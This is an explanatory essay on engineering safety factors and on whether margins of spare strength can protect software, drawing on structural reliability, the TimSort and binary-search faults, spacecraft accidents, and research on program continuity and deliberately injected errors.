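# Why safety margins transfer poorly to software and digital systems

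## What a factor of safety is and what it assumes

A factor of safety is the strength of a structure divided by the greatest load its designers expect, so a structure with a factor of 2 can bear twice that load. Engineers use factors of safety because they cannot predict load or strength exactly, and extra steel or concrete costs far less than a collapse. Builders added spare strength long before anyone put a number on it. The earliest use of the term in the Oxford English Dictionary, according to Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006), is from W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Whether anything similar can protect software depends on what the practice assumes, and critics usually object that programs break those assumptions.

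The safety margin is the distance between the expected operating condition and the condition at which failure begins. The philosopher Hansson distinguishes a safety factor, which is multiplicative, from a safety margin, which is additive. Air traffic controllers keep a margin when they hold aircraft a minimum distance apart. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (2007) opens with another example, drivers who stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. Engineers also state the margin as a percentage of the greatest expected load. Regehr's *Margin in Software Systems* lists typical values of 100 per cent for the structural parts of buildings (a factor of 2), 250 to 300 per cent for pressure vessels, and perhaps only 25 per cent for aircraft landing gear, which must be kept light.

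The designers of a floor beam expect it to carry at most 5 tonnes and calculate that it will break at 10. The factor of safety is 10 divided by 5, which is 2, and the margin is 5 tonnes, or 100 per cent of the expected load. If a tenant installs a 7-tonne printing press, and the mill supplied poor steel so that the beam actually breaks at 8 tonnes, the beam still holds. The same margin covered two unrelated mistakes, and the designers did not need to foresee either one.

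### Load and strength as two curves

Using one figure for load and one for strength is a simplification, because loads vary from year to year and strength varies from beam to beam. Suppose the heaviest load in a year averages 4 tonnes, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.6 tonnes. It exceeds 5 tonnes in about one year in twenty. Structural codes often set their "greatest expected load" in roughly this way. Clausen and Cantwell describe the common choice as the value that the load stays below in 95 per cent of cases, paired with a strength that 95 per cent of parts exceed. The factors below use the average strength instead, to keep the arithmetic short.

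Draw both quantities as bell curves along one axis marked in tonnes, with the load on the left and the strength on the right. Failures come from the region where the upper tail of the load curve meets the lower tail of the strength curve. (The area that the curves share is not itself the probability of failure; Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, warns that it overstates it.) The correct calculation appears in a report for NASA by Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*. Subtract the load from the strength to get the margin. If load and strength are independent and both follow bell curves, the margin follows one too. Its average is the difference of the two averages, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. The beam fails when the margin falls below zero, so

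P(failure) = Φ( −(average strength − average load) / √(σ_strength² + σ_load²) )

where σ is a standard deviation and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies the formula to three beams, each with a strength that varies by 10 per cent of its average.

| Average strength (tonnes) | Factor of safety (against 5 tonnes) | Average margin over the load (tonnes) | Standard deviation of the margin (tonnes) | Probability of failure in a year |
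| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.85 | about 1 in 110 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.00 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6 | 1.17 | about 1 in 7.5 million |

Raising the average strength moves the right-hand curve away from the left-hand one. The tails of a bell curve thin out very quickly, so each extra 2 tonnes divides the probability of failure by more than two hundred. A modest factor of safety can therefore make failure very unlikely. In one of Elishakoff's cases, the strength is fixed and the load varies by 5 per cent of its average. A factor of 1.155, measured against the average load, gives one failure in a thousand, and a factor of 1.24 gives one in a million.

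The factor needed depends on how load and strength are distributed. Elishakoff also considers a load that follows an exponential distribution, which makes very heavy loads much more common, and his formula then gives a factor of nearly 14 for the same one in a million. Variation in strength is a worse problem, because the spread grows with the average. As the average strength grows without limit, the fraction inside Φ approaches the average strength divided by its standard deviation. That fraction must reach 4.75 for one failure in a million, so if the standard deviation exceeds about 21 per cent of the average, no factor is enough. The exact limit is partly an artefact of the bell curve, which allows strengths below zero, but the problem is real, because doubling the thickness of every plate does not strengthen a weld that never fused.

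There is also reason to distrust the last row of the table. Hansson notes that there are often too few test data on materials to show which of several candidate curves is correct. The curves agree in the middle but can differ greatly in the tails, where failures occur.

### What the factor covers

Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson reports them, give five things for which a safety factor compensates:

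1. loads higher than anybody foresaw
2. material worse than anybody foresaw
3. imperfect theory of how the part fails
4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
5. human error, for example in the design.

Poor workmanship counts as human error. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* classes the variation in loads and materials as variability and everything else on the list as genuine uncertainty. The two curves above describe only the variability. As for the genuine uncertainty, Hansson argues that it is hard to adjust a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong.

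Some engineers have been unhappy with this. Elishakoff quotes a textbook that prefers the name "factor of ignorance", as well as A. M. Freudenthal, who thought it absurd to keep refining the analysis of stress and then compare the result with a figure obtained by dividing by a dubious empirical number. Elishakoff proposes deriving the factor from a required probability of failure. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) reply that the two methods are complementary. They say probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications it cannot deliver an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable against dangers that nobody can meaningfully quantify.

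The engineers' own targets bear them out, I think it is fair to say of the evidence, at least on the question of error.

In *Target Reliability*, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which drafts guidance on structural reliability, recommends a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 for the most common design situation. That figure applies to structures as designed, not as built, and excludes failures from human error or ignorance. A factor of safety of 2 describes spare strength, but the probability of collapse has to be determined separately because the same factor can correspond to different probabilities. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports that, across a large portfolio of designs under the European building standards, average reliability generally exceeds the target, but individual designs vary widely and a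 non-negligible share fall short.

One number can cover so many kinds of mistake because they all, like the printing press and the poor steel, use up the same reserve. It does not help against dangers that leave that reserve untouched, so engineers set separate factors for separate mechanisms, such as one for plastic deformation (permanent bending) and another for fatigue (cracking under repeated loads). These factors protect against an unknown mechanism only if it happens to draw on the same reserve as a known one.

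### The conditions behind the practice

Five conditions make all this work, and steel does not satisfy every one of them perfectly.

A factor of safety divides strength by load, and a margin subtracts load from strength, so both quantities must be on the same scale. Regehr, a computer scientist, says a system has a margin against a load only if someone can quantify the greatest expected load and show that the system works properly at a stated amount above it. This takes some care even for a steel column. Elishakoff works through the example of a 3-metre tube under both a compressive force and a bending moment. Its factor of safety is 1.85 if both grow in proportion, 2.52 if only the force grows, and 3.37 if only the bending moment grows. The factor therefore means little until the engineer specifies which load might increase.

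Adding material must also add strength, which JCSS notes is true only if the material goes in the right places. A designer can then add protection without knowing which error it will absorb, and only has to decide how much to add. Trees face the same trade-off, according to Hansson's encyclopedia entry. A stem with a large reserve of strength survives storms, but the tree may lose the competition for light to taller, more slender neighbours.

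A factor of safety also assumes that a structure that withstands one load will withstand any smaller load, including those nobody tested. A beam that has carried 8 tonnes undamaged will carry 6.37, even if no one ever tried 6.37. Toxicologists make a similar inference when they take a dose that caused no observed harm in animals and, commonly, divide it by 100, with a factor of 10 for the step from animals to people and another 10 for differences among people. Clausen and Cantwell identify the premise as a monotonicity assumption, which means that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause the harm than a larger one. Without this assumption, dividing a harmless dose by 100 could produce a harmful one.

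Structures often show damage before they fail. An overloaded steel beam usually sags before it breaks, which leaves time to clear the room and prop up the floor. This is the least strict of the five conditions, since engineers also build with brittle materials and compensate for them; JCSS advises a higher level of reliability for any part likely to collapse suddenly. JCSS's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* concedes that the degree of warning plays an unclear role in present codes.

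Finally, copies vary, so they do not all fail together. Two beams made from one drawing contain different flaws, and the load that breaks the weaker may leave the stronger standing. Their strengths are still partly correlated. JCSS's *Static Properties Of Reinforcing Steel* assumes that all the reinforcing steel on a site comes from a single mill, and puts the correlation between the strengths of bars of the same diameter at 0.9, and between cross-sections in different beams at 0.4. A correlation of 1 would mean that the strengths rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

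### Faults, failures and identical copies

How much a second copy helps depends on why the first one failed, and engineers distinguish between faults and failures. A fault is a defect in a program's text or in a design, even if it has never had an effect. A failure occurs when the system does not do what its users require. If a programmer writes a calendar that has no 29 February, the fault exists from that day on, but the failure occurs in the next leap year, when somebody misses an appointment.

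A random failure results from wear, damage or chance variation, so it happens to different copies at different times, as when two light bulbs from the same box burn out on different evenings. A systematic failure results from a design fault and recurs in every identical copy under the same conditions. If the maker of an alarm clock enters the wrong date for the change to summer time, every clock of that model will go off at the wrong hour on the same morning. Buying a second clock of that model doesn't help, because it has the same fault.

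IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, makes nearly the same distinction. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, discussed its wording on a mailing list for safety engineers. In that wording, a random hardware failure comes from degradation of the hardware, while a systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. Morgan found the definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. A definition that includes chance variation as well as wear covers that case.

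Duplicating equipment protects better against wear than against errors in specification. Suppose that a protective device fails on one demand in a thousand, purely from wear. Two such devices, failing independently, will both fail on one demand in a million. Bell, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses this multiplication to explain the benefit of duplication, but he notes that an error in the software's specification can make the duplicated parts fail at the same time. The multiplication then no longer applies, and the pair may be hardly better than one device. Bell judges such shared failures to be the limiting factor in how safe a protective system can be.

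## Whether a program has a strength that can be increased

In 2005 an Airbus A320 landed with its nose wheel jammed at a right angle to the runway. The tyre tore away and bare metal scraped along the tarmac, but the strut held. Ganssle (2014) used the landing to make the usual case against margins in software, in *Issue Number 268* of *The Embedded Muse*, a newsletter for people who program devices. A mechanical engineer can thicken a strut and an electrical engineer can specify heavier wire, Ganssle argued, but "we can't add margin" to code, where one wrong bit among hundreds of millions can crash the program.

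Programs do not wear out. Heavy use leaves their instructions unchanged, so any error in them has been there since someone wrote them. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, reasons that software is pure design and that all its errors are therefore design errors. The hardware it runs on can still fail at random.

Every copy of a program therefore has the same faults, as with the alarm clocks of one model. When the Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, its main and backup guidance computers both shut down while processing the same unexpected value, and the rocket broke up. According to Leveson, the engineers had planned only for random hardware failures, and a backup computer is a sensible precaution against those. The blog Entropic Thoughts notes that a standby database has the same limitation, because it copies any corrupted records from the main one.

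A more powerful machine does not remove faults either, and may expose them. Binary search, a standard way to find an entry in a sorted list, looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. The textbook version finds the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and dividing by 2. Many programs store such numbers in 32 bits, which cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647. Once a list has more than about a billion entries, the sum can pass that limit and wrap round to a negative number, and the program then looks for an entry at a position that does not exist. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described his shock at learning that a version from a well-known textbook, which its author had proved correct and then tested, was broken. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2025), the fault had lain dormant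 for roughly two decades, and Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had it too. A computer without room for a billion entries can never reach this fault, so buying more memory as a precaution can make the failure possible.

### Software that meets its specification

A program can also cause an accident while doing exactly what its specification requires. Leveson's clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999. Sensors in its legs signalled contact with the ground, and the flight software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the programmers did not allow for it. The cause of the loss is not certain, but most likely the software treated the false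 signal as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

It is hard to see what doubling the strength of that program would mean. In the earlier floor beam example, nobody had told the designers about the printing press either, but the spare steel carried its weight because the press needed only more of what the beam already provided. More of the program's existing behaviour would not have helped the lander, which needed different behaviour.

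Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents in aerospace come from flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. She draws on her own study of five spacecraft accidents and on Lutz's analysis of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. This is decent evidence for spacecraft, but it may not apply to ordinary software. One of the five accidents also fits the pattern less well, because an engineer entered a wrong constant in the guidance data of the Titan rocket carrying a Milstar satellite, and nobody caught the error before launch.

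### Twice as strong as a sorting routine needs to be

A sorting routine's output is either in order or not, so "strength" has to refer to something other than how well the list is sorted. Regehr's definition of margin allows for any measurable load. A program has a margin S if somebody can show that it works properly at (1 + S) × Lmax, where Lmax is the greatest load expected. If a shop expects to sort at most 10 million orders and its routine works on every list of up to 20 million, then S is 1, or 100 per cent, which corresponds to a factor of safety of 2. This margin is hard to show by testing, because each test covers only one arrangement of 20 million orders and the routine has to work on all of them.

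TimSort, the standard sorting routine of Java, Python and Android, provides a test of a margin of this kind. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that well over a billion computers, phones and cloud services use it. The routine looks for runs, or stretches of the list already in order, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged in a small table. Its design requires every waiting run to be longer than the next two combined. Lengths that obey this rule grow so quickly that even the longest list Java allows needs only 39 places in the table, one fewer than the 40 Java's programmers had provided.

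The code meant to enforce the rule checked only the latest three runs. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which runs of 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30 are waiting. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the routine merges the 25 and the 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three runs obey the rule, so the routine moves on, although 120 is now less than 80 + 45. On certain rare lists, short runs accumulate in this way until the table is full and the program crashes.

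An early bug report to the project that maintains Java, OpenJDK's *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, suggested either checking one more run or enlarging the table, though it warned that proving how much space was enough would not be easy. The programmers enlarged the table, from 19 places to 24 for lists of middling length. Java provided 40 places for long lists until De Gouw and colleagues constructed a list of 67,108,864 entries that needed 41, and the programmers raised the number to 49. During the review of that change, in OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824* (2015), one of them asked where 49 had come from and how anybody knew that it was big enough. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) showed that it was not, by constructing a list that needs 50. OpenJDK's *JDK 8203864* records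 another correction, in versions 11.0.1 and 12.

De Gouw and colleagues had objected to the larger table from the start, because it "fixes the symptom" and leaves in service a routine that nobody fully understands. However, Auger and colleagues also proved that, for lists of fewer than 2^31 entries (about 2.1 billion), the faulty routine never needs more than 86 places, compared with 39 under the intended rule. A table with a safety factor of 2.2 would therefore have given the program enough strength to tolerate the fault, years before anyone discovered it.

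Some programmers had left that much room. The developers of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, had given their version of the routine a table of 128 places. When they heard about the fault, they judged it nearly impossible to trigger but corrected the rule anyway. Python's table had 85 places, which a comment in its code described as ridiculously large, and a comment in the Java code described 85 as too expensive.

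A large table protects a sorting routine much as extra steel protects a beam. The fault did harm only by using up places in the table, and GNOME's programmers had places to spare. If somebody had written a comparison backwards instead, the routine would have returned the list in the wrong order however large the table was.

### Correctness and margin

Regehr treats correctness and margin as separate properties, and a program can have either without the other. CompCert, which translates programs into a form the processor can run, and seL4, the core of an operating system, have both been mathematically proved to meet their specifications, but neither has any margin against flaws the proof does not cover. A fault or deliberate trapdoor in one of the other tools that turn the code into a running program would make the safety argument worthless.

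Regehr's example of the opposite is his own Windows laptop, which is obviously not correct but has enough memory to tolerate memory leaks for quite a while. A memory leak is a fault that makes a program keep memory it no longer needs. Suppose a program needs 2 gigabytes and leaks 0.1 gigabytes every hour. On a machine with 16 gigabytes, it runs for 140 hours before the memory is gone, and with 32 gigabytes it runs for 300. Doubling the memory more than doubles the time before the fault matters, but the fault remains in the program.

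This is a real margin, and the laptop's owner did not even need to know there was a leak. But it guards against only one kind of fault, and the same laptop may have no protection against a buffer overflow, which lets overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. Regehr notes that one such flaw in a networked program can allow an attacker to run any code with that program's privileges. He would like an estimate that his web browser contains no more than 25 exploitable overflows and an assurance that it stays secure with up to 70, which by his formula would be a margin of 180 per cent. He presents this as a wish, and nobody knows how to supply either number. He does list other software margins that already exist, including spare processor time, error-correcting codes and longer cryptographic keys.

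### Hoare's account of over-engineering

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996), a pioneer of proving programs correct, tried to explain why the gloomy predictions of earlier decades had not come true. Of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, an analysis by Mackenzie had traced only ten or so to software errors. One of Hoare's explanations was that programmers over-engineer, like a civil engineer who builds a beam at least twice as strong as the worst load requires. He considered the practice "extremely effective" but admitted that there was no clear way to quantify it.

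Part of a program's strength is spare capacity. When memory is cheap, programmers can reserve more space than the largest record could need, and they can avoid the space-saving tricks that often go wrong. This used to make systems much less efficient. Hoare mentions losses of up to a factor of a hundred in early trials of strictly structured systems.

Programmers also distrust one another's code, and often their own. A programmer who is fairly sure that another part of the program has already handled an exceptional case will test for it again. A program that sends a message sets a timeout so that it can carry on if no answer arrives. The receiving program checks whether the message is plausible and ignores it if anything looks wrong, because its programmer assumes that the sender has set a timeout. Hoare calls this defensive programming.

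Programmers can treat stored data with the same suspicion by using software audits. For example, a telephone exchange might keep a record of which lines are busy, and an obscure fault might occasionally leave a line marked as busy after the call has ended. One wrong entry hardly matters, but if they accumulate, the exchange eventually has no free lines. An audit program checks the records at intervals and resets any suspicious entry to a safe value, without needing to know which fault produced it. Hoare reports that audits of this kind lengthened the average time between crashes of an embedded system from hours to months. Going from ten hours to two months, for instance, would be an almost 150-fold improvement.

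The last defence is a quick restart, which returns the whole system to a recent valid state. Restarts can be so fast that people notice them only in the system's log, and they work equally well after a software fault or a temporary hardware fault. The leaking program above would never run out of memory if its owner restarted it every night.

The evidence for these measures is limited. Hoare does not name the system whose crashes became so rare, and he also credits the general record of reliability to good management, testing, the gradual removal of errors and better programming methods, so we cannot tell from that record how much over-engineering contributed. But the measures should work, because leaks and wrong entries do their damage by accumulating, and audits and restarts clear them before the damage becomes serious. Audits and restarts are not much use if the same input comes back at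 once and reaches the same fault.

They also depend on which losses the system can tolerate. Hoare observes that nobody notices when a telephone exchange occasionally loses a record, but that he could hardly recommend the same practice for air traffic control. Steve Paik, one of the engineers who answered Ganssle in *Issue Number 269* (2014), raised a similar problem with the common watchdog timer, which restarts a processor when its program stops responding. A restart may be totally unacceptable in a car's engine computer while the engine is running.

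### The factor of five

Hoare writes that less than 20 per cent of a large system's code ever runs in normal testing and operation. He thinks redundant checks may be part of the reason, and that the figure "suggests an overengineering factor of five".

A beam with a factor of safety of 2 is made of the same steel throughout, so any of its spare strength can carry any extra load. Code that never runs is not interchangeable in this way, since instructions for handling a full disk don't help when a sum overflows.

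Much of the idle code was probably never protective. Hoare himself says that people use even the most general programs in highly stereotyped ways, which exercise a tiny proportion of the possible paths. The other 80 per cent must therefore include features that few customers want and old variants of routines that programmers copied rather than risk changing. The factor can also rise without making the system any safer. If a system has a million lines, of which 200,000 ever run, adding another million lines that do nothing raises the factor from 5 to 10.

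Idle code may even be a liability. Hoare reports that testers keep finding errors up to the last line they test, and he estimates that professionally written programs contain between one and ten errors per thousand lines on delivery. At that rate, 800,000 idle lines would contain between 800 and 8,000 errors, which could take effect if unusual conditions caused the code to run. Ganssle thinks the rate is higher still in exception handlers, the sections of a program that deal with errors, because they are notoriously hard to test. NASA's principles for software design cover resource margins and the exclusion of dead code in separate entries.

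Hoare warns that over-engineering reaches its limit when the extra weight and volume begin to contribute to the problem they were supposed to solve. He adds that no one knows how much of a large system consists of such code or how much it reduces reliability. Unnecessary code contributed to two of the accidents in Leveson's study. The Ariane 5 computers shut down because of an error in an alignment function that had no purpose after take-off and that the engineers had kept from Ariane 4 for "commonality". The wrong constant on the Titan rocket belonged to a filter that the satellite's manufacturer had found unnecessary but that was kept for "consistency". Both pieces of code would have counted towards a factor of five, although neither was there for protection.

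### What survives of the premise

Ganssle's claim that nobody can add margin to code is too strong. GNOME's table protected its users against a fault that nobody had found, and audits and restarts do the same for whole classes of faults. But a program still has no general strength. A beam's spare steel protects against many kinds of mistake, whereas a programmer has to choose what to keep in reserve, such as memory, time, places in a table or the ability to start again, and each reserve helps only against faults that use it up. The lander's missing requirement didn't use up any reserve. A check that compared the touchdown signal with the altitude might well have saved the lander, but somebody would have had to think of that check first.

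The Ganssle Group points out that adding margin to software greatly increases the cost of design but adds little to the cost of production, whereas the reverse is true of steel. Extra memory is an exception because it needs hardly any design work. Each additional check, however, is a new piece of design that can contain its own faults.

Some of these checks take very little work. Ray Keefe, another of the engineers who wrote to Ganssle, recommends that a program counting up to a threshold test whether the count has reached or passed it, not whether the two are equal. If the limit is 100 and a disturbance makes the counter jump from 99 to 101, the test for equality never succeeds and the program goes on counting. The looser test stops it one step late, whatever caused the jump. It takes no more code than the exact test, and it protects only that counter.

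## Whether small errors have small effects in software

The counter that jumped from 99 to 101 was off by only one, but the program kept counting forever because it tested for exactly 100. Critics of software margins think this case is typical. If an engineer slightly underestimates a load, the structure ends up slightly closer to collapse, and a margin is useful because the effect is in proportion to the error. In a program, the critics argue, a tiny error can have an effect of any size.

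The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist David Parnas. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. With his resignation he sent eight short essays on why nobody would be able to trust the shield's software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with the reasons why software is less reliable than other engineering products.

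Traditional engineering mostly deals with analogue systems. Continuous functions describe their behaviour, so sufficiently small changes in input cause only small changes in output. Parnas wrote that a continuous system "can contain no hidden surprises". Engineers test that each part stays within its normal operating range and use mathematical analysis for the rest.

A digital system has a finite number of separate states and jumps from one to another. When there are few states, engineers can test them all. Computer hardware has a vast number of states, but it consists largely of copies of a few small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Parnas observed that design errors in hardware usually turn up in the parts that do not repeat. Software has very little such repetition. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second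 would take 585 years.

Parnas thought that logic might one day do for software what continuous mathematics does for bridges, but he judged the field far from able to handle even small systems. The proofs of CompCert and seL4 have since made that judgement out of date. But these proofs work by covering every case in a specification, and they do not make the programs continuous.

The computing pioneer Edsger Dijkstra drew the same contrast in 1988 in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. Pressing a little harder on a pencil makes a slightly thicker line, and a violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune. In digital information, the smallest possible change, to a single bit, can have the most drastic consequences. Dijkstra added that there would never be a meaningful way to measure changes so that small ones have small effects.

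When somebody challenged that "never", Dijkstra (1992) answered with a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. If a memory holds n bits and flipping any one of them moves the stored value by at most 1, then no two values can be more than n apart, because at most n flips turn any pattern of bits into any other. Eight bits would then cover only the numbers from 0 to 8, whereas ordinary binary covers 0 to 255. Binary gives the bits unequal weights, from 1 to 128, so an error in the heaviest bit moves the value by 128. Dijkstra conceded that his "never" held only as long as people refuse to use exponentially many bits where a linear number is feasible. Covering 0 to 255 with bits of equal weight would take 255 of them.

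The proof establishes that flipping some bits must change the value by a large amount, but not how many bits have this effect. In an eight-bit number, flipping any one of the four lowest bits changes the value by 8 or less.

### One wrong comparison sign

Suppose that a clinic gives 2 millilitres of a medicine per kilogram for the first 15 kilograms of a child's weight, and 1 millilitre for each kilogram above that. A programmer writes:

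```
dose = 0
if weight < 15:
    dose = 2 * weight
if weight > 15:
    dose = 30 + (weight - 15)
```

The second comparison should have been "greater than or equal to". For a child of exactly 15 kilograms, neither condition holds, so the dose stays at 0.

| Weight (kg) | Correct dose (ml) | Program's dose (ml) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 14 | 28 | 28 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 16 | 31 | 31 |
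| 20 | 35 | 35 |

Tests at 10 and 20 give the correct dose, as would tests at 14.999 and 15.001. If weights are whole numbers from 1 to 100, the program is right for 99 of them. A tester who tried 100 weights at random would still miss the fault more than one time in three.

Dijkstra used the example of a hammer. People test a hammer on the smallest and largest nails they need it for, then trust it for every size in between. This is sensible for a hammer, just as it was sensible to conclude that the beam that had carried 8 tonnes could carry 6.37. Trusting the dose program on the same basis would leave some children without their medicine.

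A careful tester would try 15 anyway, because the clinic's rule mentions it. But the specification often doesn't mention the input that causes a failure. For example, a description of sorting gives a tester no reason to try the particular list of 67,108,864 entries that overflowed Java's table.

### Smooth functions and steep ones

In 1991, De Millo and Lipton challenged the premise that software lacks continuity by proving that for any program there is a smooth function, with no jumps or corners, that matches the program on all its legal states. They had accepted the premise in an earlier paper with Perlis, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which listed the absence of continuity among the things that make formal verification of real programs hard to justify.

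The theorem is correct, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A digital program has outputs only at separate points, so a smooth curve can always pass through them, but it may have to be very steep. The faulty dose program still gives no medicine to a child who weighs 15 kilograms. If the clinic records weights to the gram, the program's curve must go through 29.998 millilitres at 14.999 kilograms, 0 at 15, and 30.001 at 15.001. Somewhere in between, its slope must reach about 30,000 millilitres per kilogram, while the slope of the correct rule never exceeds 2.

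Continuity alone therefore gives little protection. The function e^x is continuous, but at x = 20, increasing the input by 0.01 adds nearly 5 million to the output. Most neural networks also compute continuous functions, so the same caution applies to them.

To draw conclusions about untested inputs from nearby tests, an engineer needs a limit on how fast the output can change. A function is K-Lipschitz if changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. Suppose someone had proved that the dose program's output never changes by more than 2 millilitres per kilogram. The test at 10 kilograms gave 20 millilitres, so the dose at 15 kilograms could be at most 30. The test at 20 kilograms gave 35, so the dose at 15 would have to be at least 25, which would rule out zero. With a limit of 30,000 instead of 2, the same tests would only place the dose between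 about minus 150,000 and plus 150,000 millilitres.

### Programs with a proven limit on their slope

For some programs, it can be proved that small errors have small effects. *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) presented a method for deciding automatically whether a program computes a continuous function. Their *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (2012) described how the method was extended to prove limits on how fast the output changes with the input, and disagreed with Parnas by name.

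Small errors in the numbers being sorted have only small effects on the sorted list, even though every standard sorting routine makes many comparisons and a tiny change in one number can reverse the outcome of any of them. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz, which means that if no number in the input changes by more than a given amount, no entry in the sorted list does either. For example, if 3, 8 and 5 become 4, 7 and 6, the sorted list goes from 3, 5, 8 to 4, 6, 7, and no entry changes by more than 1.

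The method checks whether a program's branches agree at the boundary between them. Take a program that halves x if x is greater than 2 and otherwise computes −5x + 11. Both formulas give 1 at x = 2, so a small error that sends an input to the other branch changes the output only slightly, and the program is continuous. Its steepest piece has a slope of −5, which makes the program 5-Lipschitz. The same check reveals the fault in the dose program, where the dose approaches 30 on either side of 15 kilograms but is 0 at exactly 15.

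Continuity is harder to establish for programs with loops. Hamlet argued in 2002 for treating continuity as a property of software, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that he concluded nobody could, in practice, test for it mechanically once a program contained loops. They prove continuity instead of testing for it, and sometimes need a programmer's help. In Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes, for example, a tiny change can alter the order in which the program visits places that are equally far away, so single passes through the loop are not continuous. The proof works only after the programmer has grouped those passes together.

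The system verified 11 of 13 continuous algorithms and found the best possible limit on the slope for 9 of those 11. For one of the other two, the limit grew exponentially with the cube of the input size, so it was valid but too large to be useful.

The results refute the blanket claim that software is discontinuous, but they cover less than a practising engineer would want. The proofs assume numbers of unlimited precision, whereas real machines store a limited number of digits, a limit the binary search reached. Chaudhuri and colleagues also acknowledge that complete software systems are rarely continuous.

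Sometimes the task itself is discontinuous, so even a well-written program must give very different answers to nearly identical inputs. Suppose two roads to a town are 10 and 10.1 kilometres long. If a diversion adds 0.2 kilometres to the shorter one, the shortest distance rises by only 0.1 kilometres, but the recommended route changes completely. Similarly, a shopper with exactly 20 euros can buy a 20-euro coat but not one that costs a cent more.

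*Technical Perspective*, the commentary that accompanied the 2012 paper, takes the optimistic view that if a routine computes the correct square roots of 10, 100 and 1,000, it should also work for the numbers in between. It adds that testing works in practice because programmers naturally strive for continuity. The course notes in the University of Washington's *Practice* take the stricter view that a handful of tests reveals nothing about untested inputs.

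The optimistic view seems to describe practice better. Most programmers would treat 15 like its neighbours, so passing at 10 and 20 is some evidence about 15. But that evidence depends on programmers' habits, whereas the beam carries 6.37 tonnes regardless of its designer's habits. The programmer in the clinic also had the right intention.

### Deliberate errors in working programs

Dijkstra said only that a small change *can* be disastrous, and it takes experiments to find out how often it is. Experienced programmers tend to have a story about a program that worked when it should not have. The Shape of Code's *Percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) describes one that its author wrote to imitate a Z80 processor. The program ran an operating system and several applications, one of them a little erratically, before he discovered that one of its addition instructions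 was subtracting.

In *Exploring the Acceptability Envelope*, Rinard, Cadar and Nguyen (2005) changed the comparison sign in 330 loops in Pine, a widely used mail program. They exchanged "less than" for "less than or equal to", or made a similar swap, so that each loop would run one time too many or too few. With all 330 errors in place, Pine crashed before its menu appeared, but only four of the errors were disabling. After removing those four, the researchers could send, read, forward and answer mail with the other 326 still in the program, though some dates were wrong and stray characters were scattered through the messages.

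This result overstates Pine's margin, because the researchers had used a special compiler that redirects any access outside a block of memory to the first item in the block, and had disabled the checks that halt the program when something looks wrong. They report that at least one of the 326 errors, with a standard compiler, crashes the function containing it on most executions. Only 63 of the 326 ran during the test, so a fairer count is four disabling errors against 63 tolerable ones.

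Pine is also a kind of program that tolerates errors well. A user who could no longer reach the last message with the arrow key could still reach it with Page Down. Parnas had written that the only successes he knew of with software that degrades gently came under favourable conditions. A mail program easily meets these conditions, which include spare capacity and deadlines that the system can miss without lasting harm.

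Rinard and colleagues made the same sort of change in 54 places in a video player called SurePlayer, and five of the changes disabled it. With the other 49 in place, the program ran 27.6 million extra loop iterations and the picture was poor, but viewers could still make out the three robots in the film and read the captions. All five disabling changes affected the code that works out where each part of the video file begins and ends, while most of the other 49 were in code that processes the picture.

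The experiment's most useful result is probably that an error's location mattered far more than its size. All 54 errors were the same size, a loop condition off by one, but their effects ranged from a slightly worse picture to no picture at all.

Rinard and colleagues conclude that current programs may be over-engineered, as Hoare also thought, but unlike him, they criticize safety checks for stopping programs that could have carried on. Whether a program should carry on with a doubtful value must depend on what it does, because carrying on is a good policy for displaying mail but dangerous for measuring out medicine.

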